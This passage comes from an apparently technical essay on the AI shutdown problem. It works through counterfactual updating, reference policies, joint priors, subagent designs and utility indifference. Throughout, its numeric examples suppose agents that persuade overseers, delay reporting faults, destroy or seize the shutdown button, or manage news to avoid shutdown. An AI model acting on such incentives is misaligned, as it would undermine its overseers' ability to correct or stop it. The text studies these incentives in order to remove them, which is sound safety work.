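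Uninfluenceable weights would remove these incentives, but undecided overseers may not yet have a decision for the agent to learn about. *Uninfluenceable agents* requires what the agent learns to depend on an outside fact that it cannot control. One commenter doubted that people's long-term values exist in enough detail at the start to serve as such a fact, since people construct them by reflecting. Another replied that the values are already implicit in how people's brains work. The second view is more plausible for a shutdown decision than for a whole system of values, because overseers often know what would make them stop an agent before they know whether it will happen. But they have only fixed a rule in advance, and the agent may still affect whether the rule's conditions are met.

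Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, but they leave open whether some "almost unriggable" compromise exists. Damping with a small k comes close to being one, but in the running example it doesn't change the agent's behavior until k reaches 3/7. The outside fact could also be what the overseers would have decided if the agent had left them alone.

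## Updating on what overseers would have done under a reference policy

Armstrong and colleagues repair the instruction that invited tampering by changing which reward the agent maximizes. The agent now maximizes the reward that the envelope would have contained if nobody had turned the agent on, rather than the reward that it will contain in an hour. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it can't change what someone else would have written there in its absence, and it learns nothing about that reward by tampering.

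In counterfactual updating, the designer chooses a reference policy, such as waiting passively until the overseers have decided. The agent uses everything it actually observes to infer what the overseers would have intended if it had followed that policy, and it sets its shutdown weights by this inferred intention. The overseers' real intention affects the weights only as evidence about what they would have intended under the reference policy.

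### Inferring the undisturbed decision

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates the inference with a robot at a concert. The robot is meant to give wristbands to adults at the door, and later it earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. It therefore gives everybody a wristband. The remedy is to reward it for serving people who would have had a wristband if it had always checked their ID. Only adults would have passed that check, so the robot estimates from a person's looks how likely they are to be an adult. The reward now depends on the customer's age, which the robot cannot change, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes to be adults.

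The robot never has to follow the reference policy. Checking every ID would be a poor policy to follow, because the robot loses a point for each check. A reference policy only has to be one under which the event means what the designer intends.

For the agent in the running example, the weight on shutdown tonight becomes

w = 0.9 × P(they would have stopped it | observations) + 0.1 × P(they would have let it continue | observations).

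The reference policy here is passive waiting. The agent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its overseers will stop it whatever it does, a 60 percent chance that they will stop it unless it persuades them, and a 30 percent chance that they will let it continue in any case. If it waits, it sees the decision they make without its influence and averages 5.64, as it does with ordinary updating.

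If it persuades them, a continue decision tells it much less. Such a decision now has a probability of 0.9, and in two thirds of those cases the overseers would have stopped an agent that kept quiet. The weight after a continue decision is therefore

w = ⅔ × 0.9 + ⅓ × 0.1 ≈ 0.633.

At this weight, Finish is worth 4.73 and Invest is worth 3.67, so the agent finishes the small job. It also finishes in the remaining tenth of cases, where the overseers stop it anyway and the agent scores 4.2.

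| | Score if the agent waits | Score if it persuades, before costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updating | 5.64 | 8.52 |
| Counterfactual updating | 5.64 | 4.68 |

The agent would also score 4.68 with no signal, because after persuading its overseers it makes the same choice whatever signal it receives. It would not persuade them even if doing so took no effort, and it would give up as much as 0.96 units to keep its influence out of the evidence. Its weight averages 0.66 whether or not it persuades them. These weights are uninfluenceable in the sense of Armstrong and colleagues, where the outside fact is the decision the overseers would have made if left undisturbed.

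The agent also no longer gains by forcing an early decision by lottery. A lottery's result is not evidence of what the overseers would have decided after an afternoon of checking, so the agent's weight stays at 0.66.

Armstrong and colleagues tried the method in their grid version of the career example, with walking to the mother as the reference policy. When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the counterfactual agent went straight for the money and scored 9.9. The ordinary learner first walked over to ask her, although it already knew the answer, and scored 9.5. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the case in which the ordinary learner avoided asking, the counterfactual agent fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9. These scores treat the mother's answer as correct, so the experiment tests whether the agent learns what the reference policy would have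 revealed, but not whether that policy was well chosen.

The agent still has an incentive to find out more about the overseers. If they will decide only after it has chosen its job, a reliable forecast of their decision would raise the agent's score from 4.68 to 5.64. The agent would give up to 0.96 units for one, which it might get by reading private messages, testing the overseers with hypothetical cases or building a detailed model of them. Getting a forecast does not change the average weight, so a designer who checks only for riggable weights would miss this incentive. Restricting the agent's access to such information would help, but would also deprive it of some of the evidence it needs for the inference.

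### Choosing the reference policy

Doing nothing, the obvious reference policy, isn't always harmless. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses agents that lose reward for changing the world, with the change measured against a default. An agent driving on a highway would probably crash if it did nothing. Overseers who saw it let go of the wheel would stop it at once, so with this reference policy the agent would expect an early shutdown on every ordinary drive.

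An office agent has the same problem over a longer period. Its overseers might tolerate it doing nothing for a morning, but after a month they would probably switch it off as useless. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) suggests following the road as a better default for the driving agent, but warns that such defaults are hard to define without referring to a particular task.

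Passive waiting can even give an agent a reason to keep quiet about a fault. Suppose the agent in the running example finds a fault in itself, and any overseers who hear of it will stop the agent. If it reports the fault before they decide, it learns nothing from their decision about what they would have done otherwise, so its weight stays at 0.66 and its score at 4.68. If it reports the fault after they decide, it scores 5.64. It would therefore give up as much as 0.96 units to delay the report.

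The designer can remove this motive by having the reference policy report faults promptly and honestly. Under that policy, the overseers would have heard of the fault and stopped the agent, so the agent sets its weight to 0.9 whether or not it actually reports. It scores 4.2 either way, so it gains nothing by staying silent. The same method works for other legitimate ways of influencing overseers. If the reference policy includes competent work and truthful answers, the weights reflect the confidence that such conduct would have earned, but not any confidence gained through flattery.

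This brings back the moral judgment that filtering avoided. The designer has to specify how a well-behaved agent would treat its overseers, in enough detail for the agent to predict how they would respond.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) offers practical substitutes for a full prediction. It studies agents that should not use some "delicate" part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, as a means to an end. The most principled method is to simulate how the delicate part would develop under a trusted policy. A designer who cannot do this might assume a simple rule for how it usually changes, or hold it at its present value. For shutdown weights, the simple rule could be the rate at which the overseers have stopped similar agents. Holding the overseers' intentions constant is easier still, but doing so from deployment onwards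 returns the agent to fixed weights, which later warnings cannot change.

Even a good reference policy may preserve mistakes that the agent could have helped its overseers correct. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine a rule that judges an AI's actions by the preferences people would have had if the AI had done nothing. They object that the rule gives up on helping people improve their preferences beyond that natural course. The same problem arises when overseers would have stopped a sound agent because of a misunderstanding. If the agent clears up the misunderstanding, their real decision changes, but the weights still follow the decision they would have made without the correction.

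Carroll and colleagues also show that an AI may still change people under this rule. In one of their examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and left to himself he would keep this ambition without acting on it. An AI that serves the ambition encourages him to write, and continues to encourage him after he becomes a poet and hates the life. Similarly, counterfactual updating removes the agent's reason to influence its overseers in order to shift its weights, but not other reasons, such as getting a larger budget. The overseers' plans for shutdown may then change as a side effect.

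### Knowing what would have happened

The calculation with three kinds of overseers assumed which overseers change their minds, and the agent could not learn this from experience. Trials could show that overseers decide to stop the agent 70 percent of the time if it waits and 10 percent of the time if it persuades them, but more than one pattern of changed minds would fit these figures.

| Decision if the agent waits | Decision if it persuades | First account | Second account |
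|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | 10% | 0% |
| Stop | Continue | 60% | 70% |
| Continue | Stop | 0% | 10% |
| Continue | Continue | 30% | 20% |

In the second account, persuasion works on everyone who would have stopped the agent but annoys some of the others into stopping it. If the agent tries to persuade its overseers and then hears that they will stop it, the first account implies that they would have stopped it anyway, so w is 0.9 and the agent finishes the small job. The second account implies that they would have let it continue, so w is 0.1 and the agent invests. More trials would not show which account is right, because no overseer can both hear the argument and not hear it on the same occasion. Persuasion is still worse than waiting on the second account, since it is worth 5 before costs and waiting is worth 5.64. But the agent's response to a stop decision depends on which account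 it assumes, and somebody has to supply that assumption.

Farquhar and colleagues face a related obstacle. Beyond a single timestep, experiments cannot identify the effects their agents are supposed to maximize. Additional assumptions can help a designer identify these effects, and they are easiest to justify in a simulation.

A model can also fail because two things have always changed together in its data. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *counterfactual control incentives*, describe a mobile game that matches a new player with a superior opponent who carries an expensive mace. The player loses, comes to overrate the mace and buys one. To discourage this, the designers have the matching algorithm predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the weapons had not changed. But the match also teaches the player how to use a mace. The algorithm has never seen a player with the new skill and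 the old opinion, so it can fit its data equally well by attributing the purchase to the skill. If it does, it predicts the same sale and keeps making these matches.

An agent that has always reassured its overseers while showing them good results could make the same mistake. It might attribute every continue decision to the results, conclude that the overseers would have decided the same way without the reassurance, and lower its weight to 0.1. If it planned with this model, it would see no benefit in reassurance. Trial-and-error training could still teach it to reassure them, because higher scores would follow when it did.

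### Reactions to the agent's own accident

Counterfactual updating also discards real warnings when the agent has caused them. Say the overseers in the running example have made an undisturbed decision to let the agent continue, so its weight on shutdown is 0.1. The agent then accidentally deletes some files, and the overseers announce that they will stop it tonight. Under the reference policy there would have been no accident and no announcement, so the agent keeps its weight at 0.1 and invests. With a 90 percent chance of shutdown, investing is actually worth 1 and finishing is worth 4.2.

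An agent with fixed weights loses the same 3.2 units when it ignores a message. This loss may be common, since overseers often stop an agent early because of something it did. Counterfactual updating keeps warnings unrelated to the agent's conduct, such as those about a budget cut or a change of plan, and those that its reference conduct would have provoked.

Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge a more general form of this limit. They say their method is not useful if people are to use an event to control the agent in the actual world. This objection is serious for an agent that learns its goals this way, because people could not correct the goals by changing their minds. It is less serious for shutdown weights, because the overseers can still press the button and an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ still has no general reason to resist. The overseers can no longer make the agent wind down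 its work by announcing a stop, but they can still instruct it to wind down.

Restarting the reference policy from the present is one way to restore the lost warnings. The agent would then estimate what the overseers will intend if it waits passively from now on, given that the accident has happened. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this behavior in a small simulated world, where an agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts but a person blocks the short path. Pushing the person into the river would open the path and raise the reward from 1 to 10. Their agent plans as though the person will stay put, so it takes the long way round. The experimenters also make the agent act at random one time in ten. If a random action pushes the person into the river, the agent plans from the new situation and takes the short path.

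The drawback of restarting is that the agent also accepts the results of its own persuasion. Once it has persuaded the overseers, they will let it continue if it now waits, so its weight falls to 0.1. If it foresees this and judges the future by the weights it will have later, persuasion is worth 8.52 again. To avoid this, the agent has to choose each action as if that action would not change the overseers' intentions, even though it will accept the change afterwards.

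Lindner and colleagues describe a similar choice for penalties on side effects. If the default starts on the first day, an agent that has earned its reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt may put the vase back, because the vase would have been there if the agent had done nothing. If the default restarts at every step, the agent has no reason to do this, but it may leave a front door open even though the wind will then knock over a vase inside. They conclude that the field needs a new kind of default. For shutdown weights, the designer could let the overseers restart the reference policy after a genuine accident, but the agent would then have a reason to influence what they count as an accident.

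### Using the agent's own policy as the reference

A fixed reference policy may differ greatly from what the agent really does. Taylor and Olah's proposal in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* avoids this by using the agent's own policy. Let d be the policy that the agent really follows, which may choose among actions at random, and let d′ be any alternative. B is the state of the shutdown button, C is the outcome and U is the agent's utility function. The score of the alternative is

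v_d(d′) = E[U(C)],

where A is drawn from d, A′ from d′, B from P(B | do(A)) and C from P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

The calculation draws an action from the real policy and works out what it would do to the button. It then fixes the button in that state and asks what the alternative's action would achieve. The real policy is a solution if no alternative beats it by this measure:

d ∈ argmax over d′ of v_d(d′).

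The policy determines the odds of a button press and has to be the best response to those same odds, which makes this a fixed-point condition. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which mathematicians also use to prove that games have equilibria, guarantees a solution as long as the agent can randomize.

When the overseers' decision replaces the button in the running example, the condition gives the sensible result that waiting is a solution. An agent that waits faces a 0.7 chance of a stop decision. It holds this chance constant when it considers persuasion, so persuasion would use resources and gain nothing.

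In the post's own four-action game, utility is the number of paperclips if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, utility depends on how well the AI shuts down.

| Action | Resulting state of the button | Utility if pressed | Utility if not pressed | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Not pressed | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Pressed | 5 | 0 | 5 |
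| Make 10 paperclips | Pressed | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | Not pressed | 0 | 9 | 9 |

No single action is a solution. If the AI shuts down at once, the button stays unpressed, and the AI would then do better to make ten paperclips. But if it makes ten paperclips, people press the button, and it would then do better to shut down. The same problem arises if the AI destroys the button or presses it itself.

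The only solution is to mix shutting down at once with making ten paperclips. If p is the chance that somebody presses the button, shutting down is worth 10p and making paperclips is worth 10(1 − p). The AI is therefore indifferent when p is one half, which it brings about by making paperclips half the time. By its own calculation, each action is then worth 5, more than pressing the button itself (2.5) or destroying it (4.5). Its actual utility is always 0, because somebody presses the button if and only if the AI makes paperclips.

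So the AI neither destroys the button nor presses it, as the method's designers intended. But it performs worse than it would with any policy that took its effect on the button into account. The mixture is also hard to train toward, because in decision problems where outcomes depend on the agent's policy, reinforcement learning sometimes cannot settle on a self-consistent policy even though one exists.

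### The ten-step game

Taylor and Olah's ten-step game leads to a similar result. At each step, the AI can make a paperclip, shut down for good, press a button or destroy it. Pressing the button changes the score from the number of paperclips made to the number of steps spent switched off. A human presses the button once there are eight paperclips, and the AI can see the press.

Again, no simple plan is a solution. If the AI makes paperclips throughout, the button is pressed, and shutting down immediately would have been better. But if it shuts down immediately, the button stays unpressed, so it would have done better to make paperclips. The post proposes a mixture in which the AI makes seven paperclips half the time and eight the other half, then shuts down. Under this plan, the button has a 50 percent chance of being pressed, and the plan is worth 5 by the AI's own measure.

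Commenters found a flaw in this answer. The AI can make eight paperclips, look at the button, and then shut down if someone has pressed it or make two more if not. With an even chance of a press, this plan has an expected value of ½ × 2 + ½ × 10 = 6, so the proposed mixture is not a best response.

A commenter then corrected the solution. If the chance of a press is p, shutting down at once is worth 10p, and working while watching the button is worth 10(1 − p) + 2p = 10 − 8p. These are equal when p = 5/9, so the AI works with probability 5/9 and shuts down at once with probability 4/9. It values this policy at 50/9 (about 5.6). Its actual average is only 10/9 (about 1.1), because working always leads to a press and two steps switched off, while shutting down at once earns nothing. A plan that made seven paperclips and stopped would actually earn 7 without a button press.

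Some other solutions have the AI make more paperclips after a press. Taylor looked for a decision rule that would prevent this and that the AI would have no reason to replace, but could not find one.

Farquhar and colleagues note that Taylor and Olah's proposal mostly concerns single decisions, and they generalize it to many timesteps and other choices of default. Their agents can use a trusted policy as the reference, which avoids the circular condition, but the designer then has to choose that policy and predict its effects.

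### Preset and translated odds

Armstrong's reply to Taylor and Olah, *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, suggests separating the two policies altogether. A preset distribution over actions determines the odds of each button state, and the AI optimizes its real actions against those odds. Writing e for the background evidence, the AI rates an action a by

Σ_b P(b | e) E[U(C) | b, a, e].

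This method avoids circularity, so the AI need not randomize, but its estimate of the chance of a press may be far from the true one. In the four-action game, if the reference policy is to shut down at once, the AI puts the chance of a press at zero. By the utilities in the table above, it then makes ten paperclips, people press the button, and it earns nothing. A commenter on the note gave another example, in which the reference policy is to act at random and people don't switch off an AI that does so. The AI will then be confident that nobody will press the button and won't look at it.

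Commenters suggested two repairs. The preset distribution could be a well-calibrated prediction of what the AI will do, which comes close to Taylor and Olah's condition. Or the AI could update on all its past actions and ignore only the effect of the one it is considering. It would then start watching the button as soon as it had done something that might provoke a press, much as an agent with a restarted reference policy takes an accident it has already caused as given.

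Armstrong's formula also conditions on the state of the button, while Taylor and Olah intervene on it. Three years later, another commenter pointed out that conditioning lets the AI manage the news with a lottery ticket, as in the case described earlier. Intervening prevents this.

Armstrong later described a different correction, called a translation counterfactual. The AI keeps accurate beliefs about the button but adjusts how often each button state leads to each goal. In his example, a press normally gives the AI one reward function and no press gives it another, and the two outcomes are equally likely. If the AI does something that raises the chance of a press to three quarters, it adopts the first reward function after only two thirds of presses, so its overall chance of each reward function stays at one half.

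In the running example, translation would have the agent treat some continue decisions as stop decisions. After persuasion, 90 percent of decisions are to continue. A random draw would set the weight to 0.9 after two thirds of these and to 0.1 after the rest. Together with the remaining stop decisions, this restores the original 70 percent, and the agent's expected score is 5.64 whether it persuades or waits. The agent would therefore wait if persuading lowered its score at all, but it has no other reason to keep its influence out of the evidence. It would also still gain 0.96 from an early lottery, since a lottery with the same odds needs no correction.

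Translation has a considerable advantage over counterfactual updating because it uses only the overall chances of a stop decision with and without persuasion, 0.1 and 0.7, which the designer can estimate from trials. The designer does not need to know which overseers changed their minds. The disadvantage is that the agent sometimes acts on a random draw when it could have made a reasonable inference.

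Counterfactuals can also make an agent accept shutdown without helping it plan for one. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) builds an emergency stop button by having an agent find the best action in a deliberately altered model of the world and then perform that action in the real one. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) rewards each action by its predicted value if the agent had been able to refuse all changes to its goal, including shutdown, without penalty, and had done so. A small bonus for accepting changes then makes acceptance the better choice. The agent has no reason to disable shutdown requests, because in the imagined case it could simply refuse them.

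Hudson criticizes Thornley's approach for treating a very small chance of outlasting a shutdown command as certain. But Hudson's agent also chooses its work as though it would keep running. In the running example, it would compare 10 for investing with 6 for finishing, so it would invest after any warning. Hudson's proof that the method does not reduce performance applies only up to the first request for a change, so it does not cover a larger job that shutdown leaves half done.

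## Planning as if signals were beyond influence, or compensating for their effect

Counterfactual updating requires the agent to infer what its overseers would have decided in a situation that never arose. Two other remedies don't need this inference. In one, the agent plans as if its actions could not affect the signals it receives or when it is shut down. In the other, the agent knows it can affect the signals, but compensation cancels whatever it would gain or lose when the signals change its weights.

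### One prior for signals and shutdown times

The designer starts with a table that gives a weight to every combination of signal and shutdown time, and does not change the table afterwards. In the running example, it could look like this.

| | Shutdown tonight | Shutdown tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signal | 0.1125 | 0.0125 | 0.125 |
| Continue signal | 0.0875 | 0.7875 | 0.875 |
| Total | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

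The bottom row repeats the old fixed weights. The rows above it determine how the agent responds to a signal. After a stop signal, the weight on shutdown tonight is 0.1125 / 0.125 = 0.9, and after a continue signal it is 0.0875 / 0.875 = 0.1.

Write μ(o, t) for the entry for signal o and shutdown time t. The agent gives each plan the score

Σₒ Σₜ μ(o, t) E[uₜ | plan, do(signal = o), do(shutdown time = t)].

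Finishing after a stop signal and investing after a continue signal is worth 0.125 × 4.2 + 0.875 × 9 = 8.4, while always investing is worth 8. If the agent first spends 1 unit on persuading its overseers, the score drops to 7.4, because it plans as if the chance of a stop signal were 0.125 whatever it does. It may believe that persuasion would cut the chance of a stop intention from 0.7 to 0.1, but the calculation doesn't use that belief.

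An agent that plans this way has no reason to abandon its plan later, and it gains nothing by rewriting itself or binding itself in advance. The sum splits into one part for each signal, and the agent's action after a stop signal affects only the stop part. The two weights in that part are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1, so the action that is best for the plan is also best once the signal has arrived. The same method works for the coin example with the staple and the paperclip. If the table pairs heads with a press and tails with no press, the right plan scores ½ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 2.5, which is its real expected value, and the agent still makes a staple after seeing tails.

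The weight of 0.125 on a stop signal can be quite wrong without doing much harm. If the overseers decide to stop the agent 70 percent of the time, the agent still waits for their decision, responds correctly and averages 5.64, the most it can get without influencing them. The error matters only for choices made before the signal, such as how much to prepare for an early stop. The agent also responds to warnings that it caused itself. If it accidentally deletes some files and the overseers announce that they will stop it, its weight rises to 0.9 and it finishes the small job. Under counterfactual updating, it would have invested instead.

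The table has to cover when each signal arrives as well as its content. If it covers only the content, an agent that would otherwise choose its job before hearing from the overseers can raise its score from 8 to 8.4 by getting them to decide sooner. The designer cannot list every remark an overseer might make, so in practice the table would have to be a statistical model of overseers, trained on records of other agents and then frozen.

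Forged messages are another weakness. The agent has no reason to forge a reassurance, but if somebody else does, the agent treats the message as a continue signal and invests. An ordinary updater that suspected the forgery would discount the message. The designer could define the signal as an authenticated message, but the scheme would then depend on the authentication being secure.

A signal may also contain information that the table leaves out. For example, a stop message might mean that the overseers have found a fault in the larger job. The agent plans as if something outside the world had set the message, so it infers nothing about faults while planning. If it then infers a fault from the real message, it may want to depart from its plan. The designer can add faults to the table or keep the agent from drawing the inference, but blocking the inference would keep the agent from learning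 the most useful thing a warning could teach it.

### Intervening on the shutdown time

The score above treats the shutdown time as set by intervention, whereas Neutrality+ conditions on it, so the score gives the agent no reason to manage the news. In the coin-and-arm example, an agent that supposes that an intervention keeps the button unpressed still expects heads half the time, with or without the arm. Watching and building the arm are both worth 5, so the agent won't build the arm if doing so has even a slight downside. Similarly, an asteroid that is 99 percent likely to hit the Earth stays 99 percent likely to hit, whatever the agent has promised to do with its button.

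In Thornley's robot example, the agent earns $2 if shutdown comes early. If it supposes a late shutdown by intervention, the toss is still equally likely to be poor or promising, so it expects ½ × 2 + ½ × 5 = $3.50 whether or not it builds the robot. Under Neutrality+, it expected only $2.50 from a late shutdown without the robot, because the overseers usually stop it early after a promising toss, so a late shutdown suggests a poor one. Building the robot weakened that link and raised the figure to $3.33. Supposing by intervention also removes the agent's reason to resist in the Evidence of Power case. The agent no longer treats survival after resisting as a sign of strength, so it expects two paperclips in the longer life instead of ten. With equal scales, it allows shutdown, which scores 4 paperclips against 2 for resisting.

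Intervention is harder to define than conditioning, since no real button presses itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a method that could replace intervention with a real random event. In their example, a robot gives out wristbands at a concert venue, and a human checks one guest in a hundred. If the robot's reward depends only on those cases, it behaves as though a human checked everybody, and it gives wristbands only to guests it believes to be adults. They prove more generally that an agent whose reward is constant whenever some event happens acts like an agent that thinks the event impossible, provided it cannot affect the event's probability. *forum digest corrigibility utility indifference and related control ideas* credits Armstrong with the related idea of building counterfactuals on a chaotic event that the AI cannot influence.

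For shutdown, a machine might replace both the overseers' message and the shutdown time with a random draw from the table on one day in a thousand, and the agent's utility might be constant on all other days. The agent would then plan for the days when it cannot influence the message or the shutdown time. It must never become sure that the machine has not intervened, or it will become indifferent between its actions. The overseers would also have to give up control of shutdown on the chosen days, which many would refuse to do.

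### Exploiting an agent that supposes the wrong thing

So8res's 2014 utility function relies on the same kind of intervention, and Armstrong's objection to it applies here. An outsider who can tie a promise to the variable the agent imagines being set can get the agent to give something up for nothing in return. So8res thought the intuitive fix was to stop that variable from affecting anything else in the agent's model, but called this hard to set up and very hacky. In a comment on the post, Armstrong considered having the agent refuse any deal that exists only because of how its algorithm works. He found this rule too rigid and wondered whether a probabilistic version might work.

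A plain bet is enough for the outsider, who doesn't need access to the agent's internal variables. Suppose the overseers will actually stop the agent 70 percent of the time, and someone offers the agent 1.5 units if the overseers let it continue, in exchange for 1 unit now. Using the table's 0.875 probability of continuing, the bet is worth 0.875 × 1.5 − 1, a gain of about 0.3. Its real value is 0.3 × 1.5 − 1, a loss of 0.55.

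Such losses are bearable if few people know the table and the agent has little to bet with. They matter more for an agent that trades or signs contracts, since a counterparty could keep offering the same bet. A designer could forbid explicit bets on the overseers' decisions, but many ordinary business choices include an implicit one, as when an agent signs a long lease and so bets that it will keep running.

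### A subagent for each state of the button

In Wentworth and Lorell's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, the agent consists of two subagents. One pursues the ordinary goal and plans under do(unpressed), and the other pursues shutdown and plans under do(pressed). Either can veto any action, in which case the agent takes a default action instead. Each is certain that the button will end up in the state it plans for, so both agree to give control of the agent to whichever turns out to be right. Until then, they can agree only on actions that are at least as good as the default for both. The agent therefore keeps the option of shutting down. For instance, it would not build a helper that pursued the ordinary goal forever if this made the shutdown goal harder to achieve. Neither subagent tries to influence the button, because each treats the button's state as fixed.

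One commenter looked for a way the two subagents might still conspire, using an example with three equally likely cases. The button is pressed in the first case and not pressed in the second, and both subagents get nothing in either. In the third, the AI gains control of the button, an outcome worth 6 to the first subagent and −6 to the second.

| | First subagent | Second subagent |
|---|---|---|
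| Conditioning; AI presses in the third case | 0 | −3 |
| Conditioning; AI leaves the button alone in the third case | 3 | 0 |
| Intervening; either choice | 2 | −2 |

If the subagents conditioned on the button, both would want the AI to leave it alone in the third case. Under intervention, the choice makes no difference to either. The commenter accepted that the objection had assumed ordinary conditioning.

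Another commenter worried that the vetoes would block long-term investment. Suppose an investment costs 1 unit now and brings in 10 at every later step, while the default action brings in nothing. A subagent certain of shutdown at the second step expects only the cost, so it vetoes the investment. The reply was that the subagents have different utility functions, and the shutdown subagent need not care about that unit. This answers the worry if shutting down is a goal in itself, but not if the subagents differ only in when they expect shutdown. If finishing the small job were the default in the running example, a subagent certain of shutdown tonight would value that job at 4, so it would veto both the larger job, which it would value at 0, and the staged version, which it would value at 3. A weighted sum avoids this problem because a large gain at one length can outweigh a small loss at another.

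Wentworth and Lorell extend the design to many timesteps by adding one subagent for each time at which somebody might first press the button. A commenter who considered using it for many kinds of instruction pointed out that with so many possible vetoes, at least one would be almost certain even if each were unlikely. Another thought this less serious for shutdown times, since subagents for neighboring times would want nearly the same things. Someone also noted in a reply that if the subagents do combine into a single maximizer, the probability it appears to assign to a button press will mostly reflect their bargaining power, not anyone's beliefs. The designer, who has to divide that power among the subagents, would then still face the problem of choosing a shutdown prior.

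Both subagents want an accurate reading of the button, since each expects the reading to favor it. A commenter predicted that the AI would lock the button in a vault full of sensors and keep people out, because a person could only interfere with a button that presses itself. Similarly, an agent with a joint prior would give up as much as 0.4 units (the difference between 8.4 and 8) to be able to read its signals, but nothing to keep its overseers able to send them.

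### Side effects without incentives

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* concedes that its agent would not particularly care if its work happened to kill the human operators. A commenter under So8res's post gave a milder example. If the overseers press the button with a remote-controlled robotic arm, an agent that makes paperclips may take the arm apart for its metal. The overseers could then no longer press the button, even though the agent wasn't trying to resist shutdown.

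Path-specific objectives remove an agent's incentive to control a delicate part of the world. Farquhar and colleagues draw the agent's situation as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows leads from its action through that thing to its utility. Their method cuts the arrows from the action to the delicate part. The agent then maximizes the utility its action would bring if that part developed as it would have under a default action. A joint prior does the same for signals and shutdown times, except that their values come from a fixed table. The cut exists only in the agent's planning, so its actions can still affect its overseers.

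The resulting danger is that an agent may systematically influence something it has no incentive to influence, if that thing is correlated with what the agent is trying to achieve. Farquhar and colleagues credit Armstrong and Gorman with identifying this danger. For example, if the articles that interest a reader most also radicalize them, a system that tries only to interest the reader will still radicalize them.

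Farquhar and colleagues reply that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate thing is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it seldom harm it. They compare such a thing to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since these beliefs already withstand influences from many directions. A single counterexample can show that a system is unstable, but they know of no general way to prove stability.

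Their simulation of a recommender system was not stable. It had ten types of user and ten types of article, and users became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives reduced the drift in users' tastes compared with ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy, but did not eliminate it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeatedly showed people the same topics.

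Overseers' beliefs may be less stable than voters', since overseers hear about the agent's work largely from the agent. An agent that writes clear, confident reports to help a project will also reassure its overseers, whatever its weights. Joint priors and path-specific objectives prevent it from choosing its words in order to reassure them, which should rule out the most effective manipulation. To prevent the rest, the designer has to include the damage in the agent's utility or limit what the agent can do.

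### Paying for each change in the weights

The other remedy keeps the agent's beliefs about its signals realistic and compensates it for their effect. At the starting weight of 0.2, the agent's best option in the running example is worth 8. A stop signal lowers this to 4.2, so the compensation adds 3.8. A continue signal raises it to 9, so the compensation subtracts 1. The agent therefore expects 8 after either signal, and using 1 unit to persuade its overseers would leave it with 7. The compensation exists only in the agent's utility function, so nobody has to transfer anything to the agent. Once a signal arrives, the compensation is fixed and cannot affect the agent's choice, which follows its new weights.

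The method descends from Armstrong's report *Utility indifference* (2010), which imagines an AI whose overseer sits with a finger on a detonator, and asks how to make the AI indifferent to it. Armstrong later offered an indifferent agent as a way to avoid the conflict between current and future values. In the version by Armstrong and O'Rourke, an agent that changes from reward R to reward R′ after reaching history h receives a corrective reward of

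(the most it could expect from R after h) − (what it expects from R′ after h).

They prove that before the change, the agent acts exactly as the best maximizer of R would, and afterwards as the best maximizer of R′ would. If their concert robot switches from a reward for assessing guests correctly to a reward for selling drinks, the correction cancels everything the robot would gain from handing out extra wristbands.

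A 2025 commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reinvented the idea, learned how close it was to Armstrong's, and then restated it with an example. Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If somebody presses it when he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he receives an extra £10 to make up for the longer walk, so he has no reason to want the button pressed or left alone. The commenter considers the narrow problem of switching goals solved and wonders why people still call it open.

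### Why both terms need the same observation

The correction term f in the corrigibility paper also gives the agent the difference between two scores, but it takes the ordinary score from cases without a press and the shutdown score from cases with one. The agent can therefore gain by arranging for the button to be pressed when the news is bad, as it does when it builds the arm. If both scores are calculated after the same observation, the agent gains nothing by doing this. When the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the agent receives what tails would have been worth without a press, which is 0. After heads it gets 10, so building the arm averages 5, the same as watching.

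In 2014, commenters on So8res's post worked towards this repair. lackofcheese tried adding the ordinary score given no press to the shutdown score given a press. Karl replied that the agent would now arrange a press after news that was bad for the ordinary goal and prevent one after news that was bad for the shutdown goal. Karl's own formula, which lackofcheese adopted, used the best ordinary score still available after the agent's actual observation.

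Shutdown weights need the same care. Suppose the designer calculates the compensation once, for an ordinary day, and always adds 3.8 after a stop signal and subtracts 1 after a continue signal. On the poor day described earlier, the agent's only job is worth 3.7 after a stop signal and 1.3 after a continue signal. The compensation changes these values to 7.5 and 0.3, so the agent would give up more than 4 units to raise the chance of a stop signal by 0.6. The right compensation for that day is −2.1 after a stop signal and 0.3 after a continue signal, which brings both totals to 1.6, the value of the job at the starting weight.

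### What compensation leaves unprotected

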